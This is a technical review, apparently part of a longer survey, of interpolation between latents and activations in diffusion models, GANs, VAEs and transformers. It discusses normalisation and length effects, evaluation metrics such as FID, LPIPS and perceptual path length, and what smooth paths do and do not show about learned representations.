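Bodin and colleagues tested the methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They chose 50 classes from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, inverted 50 photographs from each class in 400 steps, and paired them within the class. This gave 1,250 pairs, with three in-between images per pair for each method. A separate classifier checked whether each image still showed the right class. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a score for how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, where lower is better. (The next section defines it.)

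| Path | Correct class | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 3.92% | 199 |
| Spherical | 64.6% | 42.6 |
| Numerical search for a path of typical lengths | 62.1% | 46.0 |
| Division by √β | 67.4% | 38.9 |

Both photographs in a pair show the same kind of thing, such as two Chesapeake Bay retrievers, yet the straight path lost the class in 96% of the images. At the midpoint, the best method in the table differs from the straight path only by multiplying every number by 1.41. This raises the variance of the noise from ½ to 1, which is the variance the denoising network was trained to start from. It adds no information about retrievers and doesn't change how the two latents combine.

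With this kind of latent, a failed straight path may provide no evidence about concepts. A researcher who had run only the straight path between two latents for retrievers might have wrongly concluded that nothing meaningful lies between them.

The successes are also weaker evidence than they look. Bodin and colleagues used the class name as the text prompt when they inverted the photographs, and presumably when they generated the new images, so the latents were probably not the only source of the class. The small advantage of dividing by √β over spherical interpolation may also come partly from a difference in speed along the path. If both methods used evenly spaced weights, dividing by √β put two of the three points per pair slightly closer to the endpoints.

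### Paths that fail at the right length

Bodin and colleagues also tried latents in which every number is the same, scaled to the most likely length. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 both failed to produce realistic images from them, but succeeded with random latents rescaled to the same length. A latent evidently has to resemble random noise in more ways than its length.

Bodin and colleagues checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They treated the numbers in a latent as separate draws and measured the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and that of a normal distribution. They inverted 200 photographs with varying numbers of steps. With few steps, most latents had p-values of 10⁻⁵⁰ or lower, meaning that a real sample would almost never deviate so much. More steps helped, but many latents still had extremely low p-values even though they reproduced their photographs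 closely.

Points between latents with low p-values tended to have low p-values too, and their images were often poor. Accepting only endpoints with a good reconstruction and a p-value above 0.001 avoided many of the bad images. However, the test ignores the order of the numbers in a latent. Sorting a good latent's numbers from smallest to largest would leave its p-value unchanged, even though it would no longer look like noise.

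In the extreme case, inversion takes a single step. If generation also takes one step, the latent reproduces its photograph exactly, but the midpoint of two such latents gives one photograph superimposed on the other. More inversion steps gave realistic midpoints in the same model, so the superimposition comes from the inversion method and not from how the model represents the two photographs. The classifier doesn't reliably detect this problem either. For plain averages of three or more latents, it recognised the class in 42% of the superimposed images, against 0.3% when Bodin and colleagues inverted the photographs properly.

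Landolsi and Kahl found a related problem when averaging many latents. Suppose each inverted latent is random noise plus a small vector d that all of them share:

zₙ = d + eₙ.

Averaging N of them leaves d unchanged, but the noise terms partly cancel and their average is shorter by a factor of √N. To get back to the typical length, one has to multiply by about √N. The result is approximately

√N·d + e′,

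where e′ looks like ordinary noise. The shared part has grown by √N. With 64 latents, a bias of 0.05 in every number becomes nearly 0.4. (The approximation holds as long as d is small compared with the averaged noise.) With only two latents, the bias still grows by 41% at the midpoint.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5, the bias in the averages of inverted photographs grew roughly as this predicts, and the images degenerated as N increased. To test whether this happened because photographs of one class cluster in an unusual part of latent space, Landolsi and Kahl generated images with the model itself, added a little noise to each and inverted them. The averages still degenerated. A common implementation of version 1.5 retains about 7% of the original image signal at its noisiest step, which may be one source of the bias, but version 3.5 has the same problem without this flaw.

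Their remedy is to average the mean of each channel separately, without rescaling, and to rescale only the remainder (a latent in these models is a stack of grids, called channels). This improved image quality substantially, even for fairly small N, though quality still fell as N grew. Anyone who averages inverted latents to make endpoints should probably do the same, because rescaling the whole average to a typical length amplifies whatever the inversions have in common.

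Diffusion models also allow interpolation between partly noised images. *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that spherical interpolation assumes normally distributed endpoints, which is true only at high noise levels. Yet it typically works better at moderate levels, so vector length is clearly not the only thing that matters there.

### What carries over to transformer activations

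The formula of Bodin and colleagues requires the mean and covariance of the distribution. These aren't known in advance for a language model's activations, whose distribution depends on what the earlier layers compute. One could estimate both from a sample of real activations, but the corrected state would then match only those two properties, which don't fully describe the distribution unless it is normal.

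If two vectors have the same length and the cosine of the angle between them is c, their midpoint is √((1 + c)/2) times as long as either vector, which is 71% for c = 0 and 95% for c = 0.8. Janiak and colleagues argue that residual-stream activations lie close to a sphere because the model contains normalisation layers, and that most straight paths stay close to it because the space has many dimensions. But having many dimensions seems to have the opposite effect, because it makes unrelated directions nearly perpendicular, which is why White's midpoints are short. A straight path stays near the sphere only if its endpoints point in similar directions.

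Length matters less in a transformer than in a GAN, however. *Angular Steering* (2025) explains that models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 rescale the activation to a fixed length before every attention and feed-forward block, then multiply each number by a learned factor. The next block therefore receives the same input whether the patched vector is long or short. But the block adds its output to the vector from before the rescaling. An output of length 2 is 20% as long as a vector of length 10 and 29% as long as a vector of length 7, so later blocks can change the direction of a short midpoint more than they normally would.

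Normalisation also makes the activation's direction change unevenly along a straight path. If the endpoints have equal length and are separated by an angle θ, the direction changes 1/cos²(θ/2) times as fast at the midpoint as at the ends, which is twice as fast for perpendicular endpoints and four times as fast for endpoints 120° apart. Even an output that changed in proportion to the angle turned would therefore change slowly near the endpoints and quickly in between, which could look like a mild version of two plateaus and a switch.

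Comparing a straight path with a spherical one separates this effect from what the model has learned. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) moved activations along straight lines and along arcs that kept their length constant, and found plateaus on both. *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025) interpolated the direction spherically and changed the length steadily from one endpoint's to the other's. The plateaus also persisted in a version of the model without layer normalisation, so normalisation probably doesn't fully explain them.

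Keeping the length fixed is not always the most natural choice either. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) studied seven language models. Simple classifiers could detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity about as well from an activation's direction as from the full activation, while the activation's length alone was nearly useless. Lengths varied much more in Gemma than in the Llama and Qwen models. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations strongly towards a concept, making them 20% longer disrupted the models' predictions of ordinary text less than keeping their length fixed did. Trying several lengths at the midpoint would be a reasonable way to check whether the output depends on length.

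A midpoint can also have an unnatural direction, which rescaling won't fix. Heimersheim and Mendel model an activation as the sum of roughly 100 active features out of perhaps 20,000. If this is right, the midpoint of two unrelated activations has about 200 active features, each at half strength. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common interventions push activations away from their natural distribution, even when the model then behaves as expected. Some of this divergence is harmless because it doesn't affect what later layers compute. But in the paper's artificial examples, divergence activates pathways that no ordinary input uses, and the model still gives the expected output. A coherent output halfway along a path could in principle arise this way.

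Standard checks for unnatural activations may miss midpoints. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, fits a normal distribution to ordinary activations and computes the Mahalanobis distance of each patched one, which is its distance from the mean, scaled by how much activations vary in each direction. It flags activations that are too far away. But no point on a straight path is farther from the mean by this measure than the farther endpoint, so if neither endpoint is flagged, no point between them will be. White's midpoints would also pass, because they are too close to the mean, so for interpolation the check needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

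A learned model of activations can capture more than a mean and covariance. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on a billion residual-stream activations from Llama models. Adding noise to an altered activation and then denoising it with this model moves it back towards the natural ones. Luo and colleagues used this to make steered text more fluent. One could apply the same procedure to midpoints, but the corrected state may lie some way off the original path, so one should report how far it moved. Their model also treats each token position separately, so it can't detect a midpoint that would be natural elsewhere but doesn't fit the rest of the prompt. (Another option is to replace the straight path with a curve fitted to real activations, which a later section covers.)

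Random activations are a useful control if they are realistic enough. Heimersheim and Mendel found that moving GPT-2's activations in uniformly random directions changed the output much less than moving them in random directions that matched the mean and covariance of real activations. A path between almost any two prompts would therefore look special when compared with uniformly random directions.

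## Measuring whether the states in between give coherent outputs

People who call a path coherent may mean that each output is plausible by itself, that the outputs change gradually, or that the middle outputs mean something between the endpoints. A path can have one of these properties without the others. For example, *SeGMA* (2019), a paper on autoencoders, shows a path from the digit 6 to the digit 9 that passes through a 4. The 4 is plausible, and the images may change smoothly on the way to it, but few people would say that a 4 lies between a 6 and a 9.

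### Plausible images

The standard score for generated images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images. One runs both sets through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and records 2,048 numbers per image from a late layer. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average vectors of the two sets, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices (which describe how much each number varies and which ones vary together), then

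FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single number per image, this becomes (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

Two very different sets can therefore have an FID of zero. If real images gave a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a generator that only produced −1 and 1, equally often, would have an FID of zero. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, use this weakness to lower FID without visibly changing the images. They also note that estimating the covariance takes at least about 2,048 images, and that evaluations usually use 10,000 or 50,000. Bodin and colleagues had 3,750 in-between images per method, so we can reasonably compare their FIDs with each other but not with those from other papers.

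FID may also be insensitive to shape. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) shows generators with identical FIDs but markedly different image quality. Karras and colleagues suspect that classifiers like Inception-v3 rely more on texture than people do. If so, a path on which a dog's fur stayed realistic while its body became distorted could still get a fairly good FID.

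Using the endpoints themselves as the real images creates another problem. *CHIMERA* (2025), a paper on morphing one photograph into another, computes an FID for each pair of photographs by comparing the two with the images generated between them. A path that repeated the first photograph and then switched to the second would score very well, even though it contained nothing in between the two.

A simpler measure is classifier accuracy, the share of in-between images that a separate classifier assigns to the expected class. It also works with far fewer images. But the expected class is only obvious when both endpoints belong to the same class. The classifier may also accept images that a person would reject, such as the superimposed photographs in the previous section.

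### Gradual change in images

To measure how much an image changes from one step to the next, researchers often use LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). *CD-RCM* (2026) gives it as

LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ wₗ‖φₗ(x) − φₗ(y)‖²,

where φₗ(x) is the activation at layer l when a pretrained image network processes x. The weights wₗ come from fitting the score to people's judgements of similarity. LPIPS is lower for images that look more alike.

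Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, the paper that introduced StyleGAN, built perceptual path length (PPL) on a distance of this kind. They wanted to detect paths on which the image changes more than it needs to, for example because a feature missing from both endpoints appears in the middle. For a generator G and random latents z₁ and z₂,

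PPL = E[ d(G(s(t)), G(s(t + ε))) / ε² ],

where s(t) is the spherical path from z₁ to z₂, d is the perceptual distance, t is a random number between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.0001. E means the average, which they took over 100,000 samples. StyleGAN first converts each latent into an intermediate latent, and for paths between those they used the same formula with a straight path. The division is by ε² rather than ε because d is a squared distance.

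PPL therefore averages the square of the speed at which the image changes. If a path has total perceptual length L, this average is L² plus the variance of the speed. If the speed is steady, PPL is L². If the image stays the same for 90% of the path and changes only in the remaining 10%, its speed there is 10L, so PPL is 0.1 × (10L)² = 10L². A path with steady speed and about 3.2 times the length has the same PPL, so PPL can't distinguish a sudden switch from a roundabout route.

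PPL also does not measure whether the generator can produce varied images. A generator that always produced the same image would score zero, the best possible result, so Karras and colleagues warned in 2019 against simply minimising PPL.

Papers on image morphing often add up LPIPS between neighbouring frames instead. Because LPIPS is a squared distance, doubling the number of frames on a smooth path roughly halves the total, so totals are comparable only for equal numbers of frames. *DiffMorpher* (2023) uses 17 frames and also reports the variance of LPIPS between neighbouring frames, which helps to distinguish a path that changes unevenly from one that is long.

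LPIPS scores can differ from human judgments. *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (2026) found that LPIPS ranked images restored by GANs above ones restored by diffusion models, although people judged the diffusion results better. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) points out that a low LPIPS can also hide a small but important change. For example, if the part under test is an earring on a face, adding or removing it might barely change the score.

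### Outputs that mean something in between

The meaning of an intermediate output is easiest to judge when the correct output is known. Mi, He and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Latent-Space Interpolation via a Quantitative Evaluation Framework*, used pictures of chairs from different angles. If a VAE encodes the views at 30° and 90°, the midpoint of their latents should decode to something like the real view at 60°. They compared the decoded and real images for 2,000 such triples of views. They ran the same test on a citation network that grew over time, which the model had to reconstruct at an intermediate date.

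On computer-rendered chairs, the mean squared error was 0.133 for straight paths, 0.151 for spherical paths and 0.131 for straight paths rescaled as in the previous section. The rescaled paths also did best on photographed chairs, but the spherical paths did best on citations.

Mi and colleagues call this only a proxy, because nothing in the VAE's training requires equal steps in latent space to be equal steps in angle. A path that showed the 60° view at t = 0.4 would score worse for reaching it too early. Squared error also tends to favour a blurred average over a sharp chair at a slightly wrong angle. Training can also target this measure directly. When Mi and colleagues trained the model to produce the intermediate views, the error on rendered chairs fell from 0.131 to as little as 0.047.

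Berthelot and colleagues' line images allow a stricter test, since only the angle varies. They matched each decoded image to the most similar real line and read off its angle. Their Smoothness score is the largest change in angle between neighbouring images, divided by the total change, minus the value for perfectly even steps. With 11 images, even steps score 0 and a single jump scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A separate score, Mean Distance, measures how far the decoded images are from the matching real lines, so a path that jumps between two perfect lines does well on it despite having a poor Smoothness score.

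### Sentences

For text, the usual fluency score is perplexity. A separate language model reads the sentence and assigns a probability pᵢ to each of its N tokens given the ones before it, and the perplexity is

exp(−(1/N)·Σᵢ log pᵢ).

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Low values usually indicate fluent text, but repetitive text and exact copies of an endpoint can also have low perplexity.

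Smoothness scores for text compare neighbouring sentences, either by counting changed words or by measuring the distance between sentence embeddings. But a sentence can't change by less than a token. If the decoder always picks the most probable token, 50 states on a path may produce only four or five different sentences, even when the underlying probabilities change steadily. The resulting plateaus come from the decoder's choice of words.

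Mi and colleagues didn't test their idea on text, but it carries over to any attribute with a known order. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* in effect applies it to next-token probabilities by checking whether the probability passes through Tuesday and Wednesday on the way from Monday to Thursday.

### Scores for patched language models

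When researchers patch activations into a language model, they can compare its outputs numerically without generating any text. *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* uses the relative distance

‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖),

where x is the output at some point on the path and A and B are the outputs at its two ends (rather than the patched activations). It runs from 0 to 1, and it equals t if the output moves from A to B in a straight line at a steady speed.

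Two outputs that are far apart can have the same relative distance. Suppose A is (0, 0) and B is (2, 0). The relative distance is 0.5 at (1, 0), which is halfway between them, and also at (1, 50), which is far from both. The ratio approaches 0.5 as an output moves far away from A and B, so outputs that are breaking down can look like they are moving steadily towards the middle. Janiak and colleagues instead divided the distance from A by the distance between A and B, which gives 0.5 for the first point and about 25 for the second. It seems sensible to report both measures.

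The experimenter also has to choose where to measure the output. Heimersheim and Mendel used either the distance between activations at a late layer or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), between two next-token distributions p and q.

The logit difference is easier to interpret. It is the logit (a token's score before conversion into a probability) of B's top answer minus the logit of A's top answer, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 along the path. Because it ignores every other token, it can change smoothly while a third token becomes the most likely answer.

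Using probabilities instead of logits can also create plateaus. Suppose the logit difference rises linearly from −8 to 8. Considering only the two answers, the probability of B's answer is 1/(1 + exp(−difference)), which is 0.02 at t = 0.25 and 0.98 at t = 0.75. The probability curve therefore looks like two plateaus with a switch between them.

To detect breakdowns, *Manifold Steering* adds up the probability of all tokens outside the concept, such as every token that isn't a day of the week. This total should be compared with its value in ordinary runs, because a model might reasonably begin its answer with "The". The total doesn't show whether the answer is correct, since it stays low if the model confidently names the wrong day.

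The paper's measure of distance from natural outputs is broader. The researchers average the model's ordinary output distributions for each weekday and fit a curve through the averages. For each patched output p, they find the distribution q on the curve with the smallest Bhattacharyya distance,

−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is 0 when p and q are identical and grows as they overlap less. They then average this distance along the path. But the parts of the curve between weekdays are themselves interpolated, so the model may never have produced those distributions. A path that stays at Monday's natural output and then jumps to Thursday's also scores well.

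Averaging across prompts can hide sudden switches. If 16 prompts each switch at a different t, their average curve rises gradually. Janiak and colleagues avoid this by finding the steepest slope on each path and then reporting the median of those slopes.

### Baselines

These scores mean little without something to compare them with.

- **Cross-fade.** Mixing the pixels of two images takes no network at all. A latent path has to beat this on plausibility, since a cross-fade already changes gradually. The equivalent for next-token predictions is a weighted average of the two output distributions.
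- **Untrained network.** Janiak and colleagues ran their test on models with random weights and found nearly straight curves. Gradual change alone is therefore no sign that training has organised the concept.
- **Random direction of equal length.** One replaces the endpoint B with A plus a random vector as long as B − A. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) makes a similar comparison, replacing an activation either with one from a matched prompt or with a random vector of the same length, to separate the effect of the imported content from that of disrupting the model. As in the previous section, the random vector has to be realistic. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, improved an earlier random baseline, and the errors of sparse autoencoders (tools that rebuild activations from learned features) then no longer looked abnormally harmful.
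- **Unrelated endpoints.** If paths between unrelated inputs score as well as paths between neighbouring weekdays, the result isn't specific to weekdays.

The tested paths should also be chosen at random. In *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, Michelis and Becker (2021) show that the smoothness of a straight path depends heavily on where it lies in the latent space, and they recommend sampling the whole space rather than picking a few examples by hand.

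### Scoring two invented paths

Suppose a model answers questions about weekdays, and we interpolate from Monday to Wednesday. The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the probabilities of Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and all other tokens, in that order.

| t | Gradual path | Path with plateaus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.60, 0.06, 0.20, 0.14 | 0.88, 0.08, 0.02, 0.02 |
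| 0.5 | 0.35, 0.06, 0.35, 0.24 | 0.06, 0.86, 0.06, 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.20, 0.06, 0.60, 0.14 | 0.02, 0.08, 0.88, 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.02, 0.06, 0.90, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.06, 0.90, 0.02 |

Suppose also that the model's natural outputs for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday are the first, third and last rows of the path with plateaus. The table below adds a cross-fade, which is the weighted average of the two endpoint distributions, and gives distances calculated directly from the four probabilities.

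| Score | Gradual path | Path with plateaus | Cross-fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative distance at t = 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Relative distance at t = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rescaled logit difference at t = 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Largest step, as a share of the distance between the endpoints | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Sum of squared steps | 0.46 | 2.57 | 0.39 |
| Highest probability of other tokens | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
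| Largest Bhattacharyya distance from the nearest natural output | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Highest probability of Tuesday | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

The gradual path does much better than the path with plateaus on the scores for gradual change, including the sum of squared steps, the closest equivalent here to perceptual path length. The cross-fade beats the gradual path on most of those scores and on both plausibility scores. The path with plateaus has the worst steps, partly because going through Tuesday is a detour in the space of probabilities, but it is the only path that ever gives Tuesday as the answer. At t = 0.5, all three paths have the same relative distance, although the path with plateaus gives a confident Tuesday and the other two are split evenly between Monday and Wednesday.

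If we replace the midpoint of the path that has plateaus with another copy of Monday's output, the path skips Tuesday, but its outputs are just as natural as before.

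## Results in GANs and variational autoencoders

Interpolation tests began with image models, and most of the well-known results date from 2012 to 2021. Newer generators perform better, but the arguments linking coherent interpolation paths to well-organised representations come from this period, and the original papers often contain enough evidence to check them.

### Mixing at deeper layers

Bengio and colleagues expected deeper layers to flatten the region that plausible images occupy, so that straight paths between images would stay inside it. To test this, they trained two-layer deep belief networks and two-layer contractive autoencoders, both early kinds of network that learn without labels, on handwritten digits and small pictures of faces. They then mixed pairs of images as raw pixels, first-layer activations and second-layer activations, and converted each mixture back into an image.

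Mixing the pixels of a face with those of its 200th nearest neighbour gave two overlapping mouths, while mixing at the second layer gave a single mouth. Bengio and colleagues took this as evidence that deeper layers better separate factors such as identity and pose. When a face was mixed with its nearest neighbour, depth made no visible difference.

Two other measurements in the paper weaken that inference. Adding random noise to the activations also gave more plausible images at the second layer than at the first, though less plausible ones than mixing did. The deeper layer therefore had more room for plausible images in every direction, not only between real examples. Bengio and colleagues had predicted this too, but it means a midpoint can look good even if the layer hasn't separated the factors. They also measured separation more directly, by training a linear classifier on the pixels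 together with the activations. For the contractive autoencoder on faces, the log-likelihood score for the quality of generated samples rose from 592 to 2,110 between the layers, but the classifier's error fell only from 25.4% to 24.8%, a change well within the uncertainty.

When the endpoints belonged to different classes, interpolating in the deeper layers didn't change the image gradually. Bengio and colleagues write that "one almost jumps from a high-density region (of one class) to another", and they count this as a success because the path avoids implausible images. Three years later, Radford and colleagues listed sharp transitions as a possible sign of memorisation.

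### Walks and arithmetic in DCGAN

Radford and colleagues introduced DCGAN, which generates a 64 × 64 image from a latent of 100 random numbers. They trained it on about three million photographs of bedrooms and generated images along paths between nine random latents. All of the images looked plausibly like bedrooms. A room without a window slowly gained a giant one on one path, and what seemed to be a television turned into a window on another. They inferred from changes like these that the model had learned "relevant and interesting representations".

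Radford et al. (2015) removed about 275,000 near-duplicates from the training set and showed that their model already produced recognisable bedrooms after seeing each photograph once. Both are better reasons to doubt memorisation than the gradual changes seen in walks through latent space, which add little evidence because the generator had three million photographs it could have stored.

The walks are also weak evidence that the model builds rooms from parts. A real television doesn't gradually become a window, so the images in the middle of that path presumably show how a smooth generator interpolates between two bright rectangles. Another experiment in the paper tests for parts much more directly. Radford and colleagues marked 52 windows in 150 generated images and fitted a classifier to recognise windows from the activations of a late layer. They then removed the 200 feature maps with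 positive weights in the classifier and generated new rooms. Most of the windows disappeared, sometimes replaced by a door or a mirror, while the overall layout stayed similar. This suggests that the late layer represents windows somewhat separately from the rest of the room, but it doesn't show that the latents do.

For the latents, the better evidence is arithmetic. If latents factorise additively, then

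smiling woman − neutral woman + neutral man

should give a smiling man. This calculation predicts one combination from three others, so it tests the parallelogram that a single path leaves out. Sums of this kind gave unstable results when Radford and colleagues used one latent per concept, but consistent ones when they averaged three. The same arithmetic on pixels gave noisy overlaps. They also made a "turn" vector from faces looking left and right, and found that adding it to random latents reliably rotated the face.

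Averaging helps partly because the details of individual faces cancel out. But it also corrects the length of the vector. Combining three independent latents in this way triples the variance of each number, which makes the result about 1.7 times too long. Averaging three latents per concept first divides the variance by three, which restores the usual length. Some of the instability may therefore have come from unfamiliar lengths and not from the concepts. (Mi and colleagues note, following earlier work, that this kind of analogy takes latents out of the distribution used in training.)

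Radford and colleagues judged the results by eye and gave no success rate. A GAN has no encoder, so they couldn't compare the calculated latent with the latents of real smiling men. The calculated latent only had to fall within the region that the generator turns into smiling men, and that region could be large. I therefore think the arithmetic supports the claim that latents are roughly additive for a few attributes of faces, which is still more than the walks support.

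### StyleGAN's two latent spaces

StyleGAN (Karras et al.) has two latent spaces in which to interpolate. An eight-layer mapping network converts a random latent z into an intermediate latent w, each a vector of 512 numbers. The generator uses w to set the strength of image features at each of its layers.

The extra space, w, is useful because z has to follow a fixed distribution. Suppose the training photographs include no men with long hair. Every likely value of z should still produce a realistic face, so z has no region for long-haired men, and the directions for hair length and sex have to bend around the missing combination. The training data then prevent z from factorising additively, however well the later layers handle hair and sex. No fixed distribution constrains w, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending. Karras and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not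 test it on a dataset with a known gap.

They compared the spaces on photographs of faces, using perceptual path length and separability. To measure separability, they labelled generated images with classifiers for 40 attributes, such as whether the face is male or female, and fitted a linear classifier to predict each label from the latent. The separability score measures how much uncertainty about the labels remains after these predictions, and a perfect score is 1. Lower is better on both measures.

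| Generator | Space | Path length | Path length at the endpoints only | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | z | 412 | 415 | 10.8 |
| Traditional with mapping network | z | 896 | 902 | 170.3 |
| Traditional with mapping network | w | 325 | 212 | 6.5 |
| Style-based, no noise inputs | w | 446 | 377 | 3.6 |
| Style-based, with noise inputs | w | 201 | 161 | 3.5 |
| Style-based, with noise inputs and 90% mixing | w | 234 | 196 | 3.8 |

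The second and third rows describe the same generator and the same images, but paths look much straighter through w than through z, where they look badly tangled. A statement that a network interpolates well or badly is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the space in which the researcher interpolated.

The noise inputs are random numbers that StyleGAN adds at each layer for details such as the placement of individual hairs. They cut the path length by more than half but left separability almost unchanged, so path length can improve a lot without the space separating attributes any better. Presumably the path length fell because w no longer had to control those details, so fewer of them changed along a path.

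The mixing row is more surprising because the network became better at recombining parts of images but slightly worse at interpolating, which is difficult to explain if both measure the same property. For this version, Karras and colleagues generated 90% of the images used in training from two latents, one for the generator's earlier layers and the other for its later layers. The trained network can combine the pose, face shape and glasses of one face with the colours of another. Mixing during training made such combinations more realistic, lowering FID from 8.2 to 5.1 for images made from two latents, but it also made the paths about 17% longer.

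Unlike paths in z, paths in w may pass through points that the mapping network never produces, and the generator may handle these points badly. The table is consistent with this, since images along paths in w change faster over the whole path than near its endpoints, while for paths in z the two rates are almost the same.

In StyleGAN2, Karras and colleagues (2019) added a path-length penalty to the training objective, which made it much easier to recover the latent for a given image. Smooth paths in later StyleGAN models are therefore partly a result of training for smoothness.

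### Training an autoencoder to interpolate

Berthelot and colleagues made interpolation an explicit training objective with the critic described earlier. They kept the mixing proportion t between 0 and 0.5, because the critic can't tell which endpoint counts as the first. The autoencoder minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·d(x̂ₜ)²,

where x̂ is the reconstruction of image x, x̂ₜ is a decoded mixture, d is the critic's estimate of t, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The second term rewards realistic mixtures, but nothing in the formula asks for gradual change. An autoencoder that always jumped from one realistic image to another could also satisfy it.

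The autoencoder with the critic rotated the lines smoothly and had the best scores for both realism and smoothness, though it sometimes rotated them further than necessary. Among the existing methods, the adversarial autoencoder, which uses a discriminator to give the latents a chosen distribution, had the best Smoothness score (0.14, against 0.74 for dropout), but its images got worse in the middle of the path. The VAE's paths were erratic, but it reproduced the lines accurately and generated realistic new ones. Berthelot and colleagues conclude that good interpolation "may not follow from an effective generative model".

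To test whether better interpolation comes with more useful latents, they then trained a one-layer classifier to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographed house numbers (SVHN) from 256-dimensional latents.

| Input to the classifier | MNIST accuracy | SVHN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 92.3% | 23.5% |
| Plain autoencoder | 93.9% | 22.7% |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 90.0% | 22.8% |
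| VAE | 98.7% | 66.3% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 98.5% | 77.9% |
| Autoencoder with the critic | 99.0% | 85.1% |

The critic clearly helped. Berthelot and colleagues suggest "a possible link" between interpolation and useful representations, and their caution is appropriate because the results for the other autoencoders don't support a close link. The adversarial autoencoder usually gave realistic interpolations on real images, but its latents were no more useful than pixels. The denoising autoencoder came second on SVHN, even though it often produced cross-fades on the lines and blurry mixtures on real images. The critic may have improved the latents in a way that has little to do with smooth paths.

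*Mixing Consistent Deep Clustering* (Lutscher and Stol, 2020) trains for the opposite behaviour. It requires mixtures to look realistic and to resemble one of the two inputs, which favours a sudden switch over a gradual change. This improved clustering for three kinds of autoencoder, including the one with the critic, which makes sense because clustering is easier when there are clear gaps between groups. More useful latents can therefore occur with either gradual or sudden paths, and the training objective can determine which a researcher finds.

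Outputs can also mislead because a path can produce better images while lying further from the states that the network uses for real inputs. This happened with the computer-rendered chairs that Mi and colleagues rotated. They had an encoder and the real in-between views, so they could compare each interpolated latent with the real view's latent. Spherical interpolation came closer to the real latents than the straight path did, with a mean squared error of 0.021 against 0.078, but it produced worse images.

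### Paths between sentences

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) applied the test to text in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. They trained a VAE in which a recurrent network (a language model that processes one word at a time) generates a sentence from a single latent vector. Decoding points along paths between the latent vectors of known sentences produced coherent new sentences, although the model's results on ordinary language modelling were negative.

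Interpolation produces much less coherent sentences in a plain autoencoder than in a VAE. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) explains that a plain autoencoder places sentences far apart with empty regions between them, whereas a VAE fills those regions because part of its training objective keeps latents close to a bell-shaped distribution. If this is right, the VAE's coherent sentences are largely due to that part of the objective, which doesn't refer to subjects, verbs or any other parts of a sentence.

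The decoder can also make interpolated sentences fluent, because a language model that predicts each word from the previous ones needs little help from the latent to produce fluent text. At the extreme, training drives the latents so close to the bell-shaped distribution that they carry no information about the sentence, and the decoder doesn't use them. Every path then consists of fluent sentences. Text VAEs need special training schedules to prevent this, so checking fluency alone is especially risky for them.

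Papers can also overstate how smooth an interpolation is. *Syntax-Infused Variational Autoencoder for Text Generation* (2019) shows six sentences along an interpolation path and describes the transitions as smooth. The first four are about a player, and neighbouring ones share phrases such as "one of the first two" or "until the end of". The fifth is about the members of an "american war association" and has almost nothing in common with the fourth. The sentences are mostly grammatical, but I would call this a gradual change followed by a jump.

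*Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) examines whether particular parts of a sentence persist along an interpolation path. It uses Optimus, a VAE with BERT as its encoder and GPT-2 as its decoder. Zhang divides a sentence into pairs of a role and its content, such as "animals" as the one who acts, and proposes that the latents for each pair fill a convex cone, a region that contains every positively weighted sum of its members. If both endpoints are in a pair's cone, every point between them is too, so the pair should persist along the whole path.

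In one of the thesis's examples, the path runs from "a beach ball is a kind of container" to "an atom is a kind of particle". The sentences in between all keep "is a kind of", as predicted. Their subjects are a pool table, a balloon, a magnet, a neutron and a proton, which don't seem to be in any order (a pool table is larger than either endpoint, and a neutron is smaller than an atom). Another path connects two sentences with different structures and passes through "1 in 6000 is equal to 27 in 10 years". As with convex regions in general, the fact that a shared part persists is weak evidence that the network composes sentences from parts.

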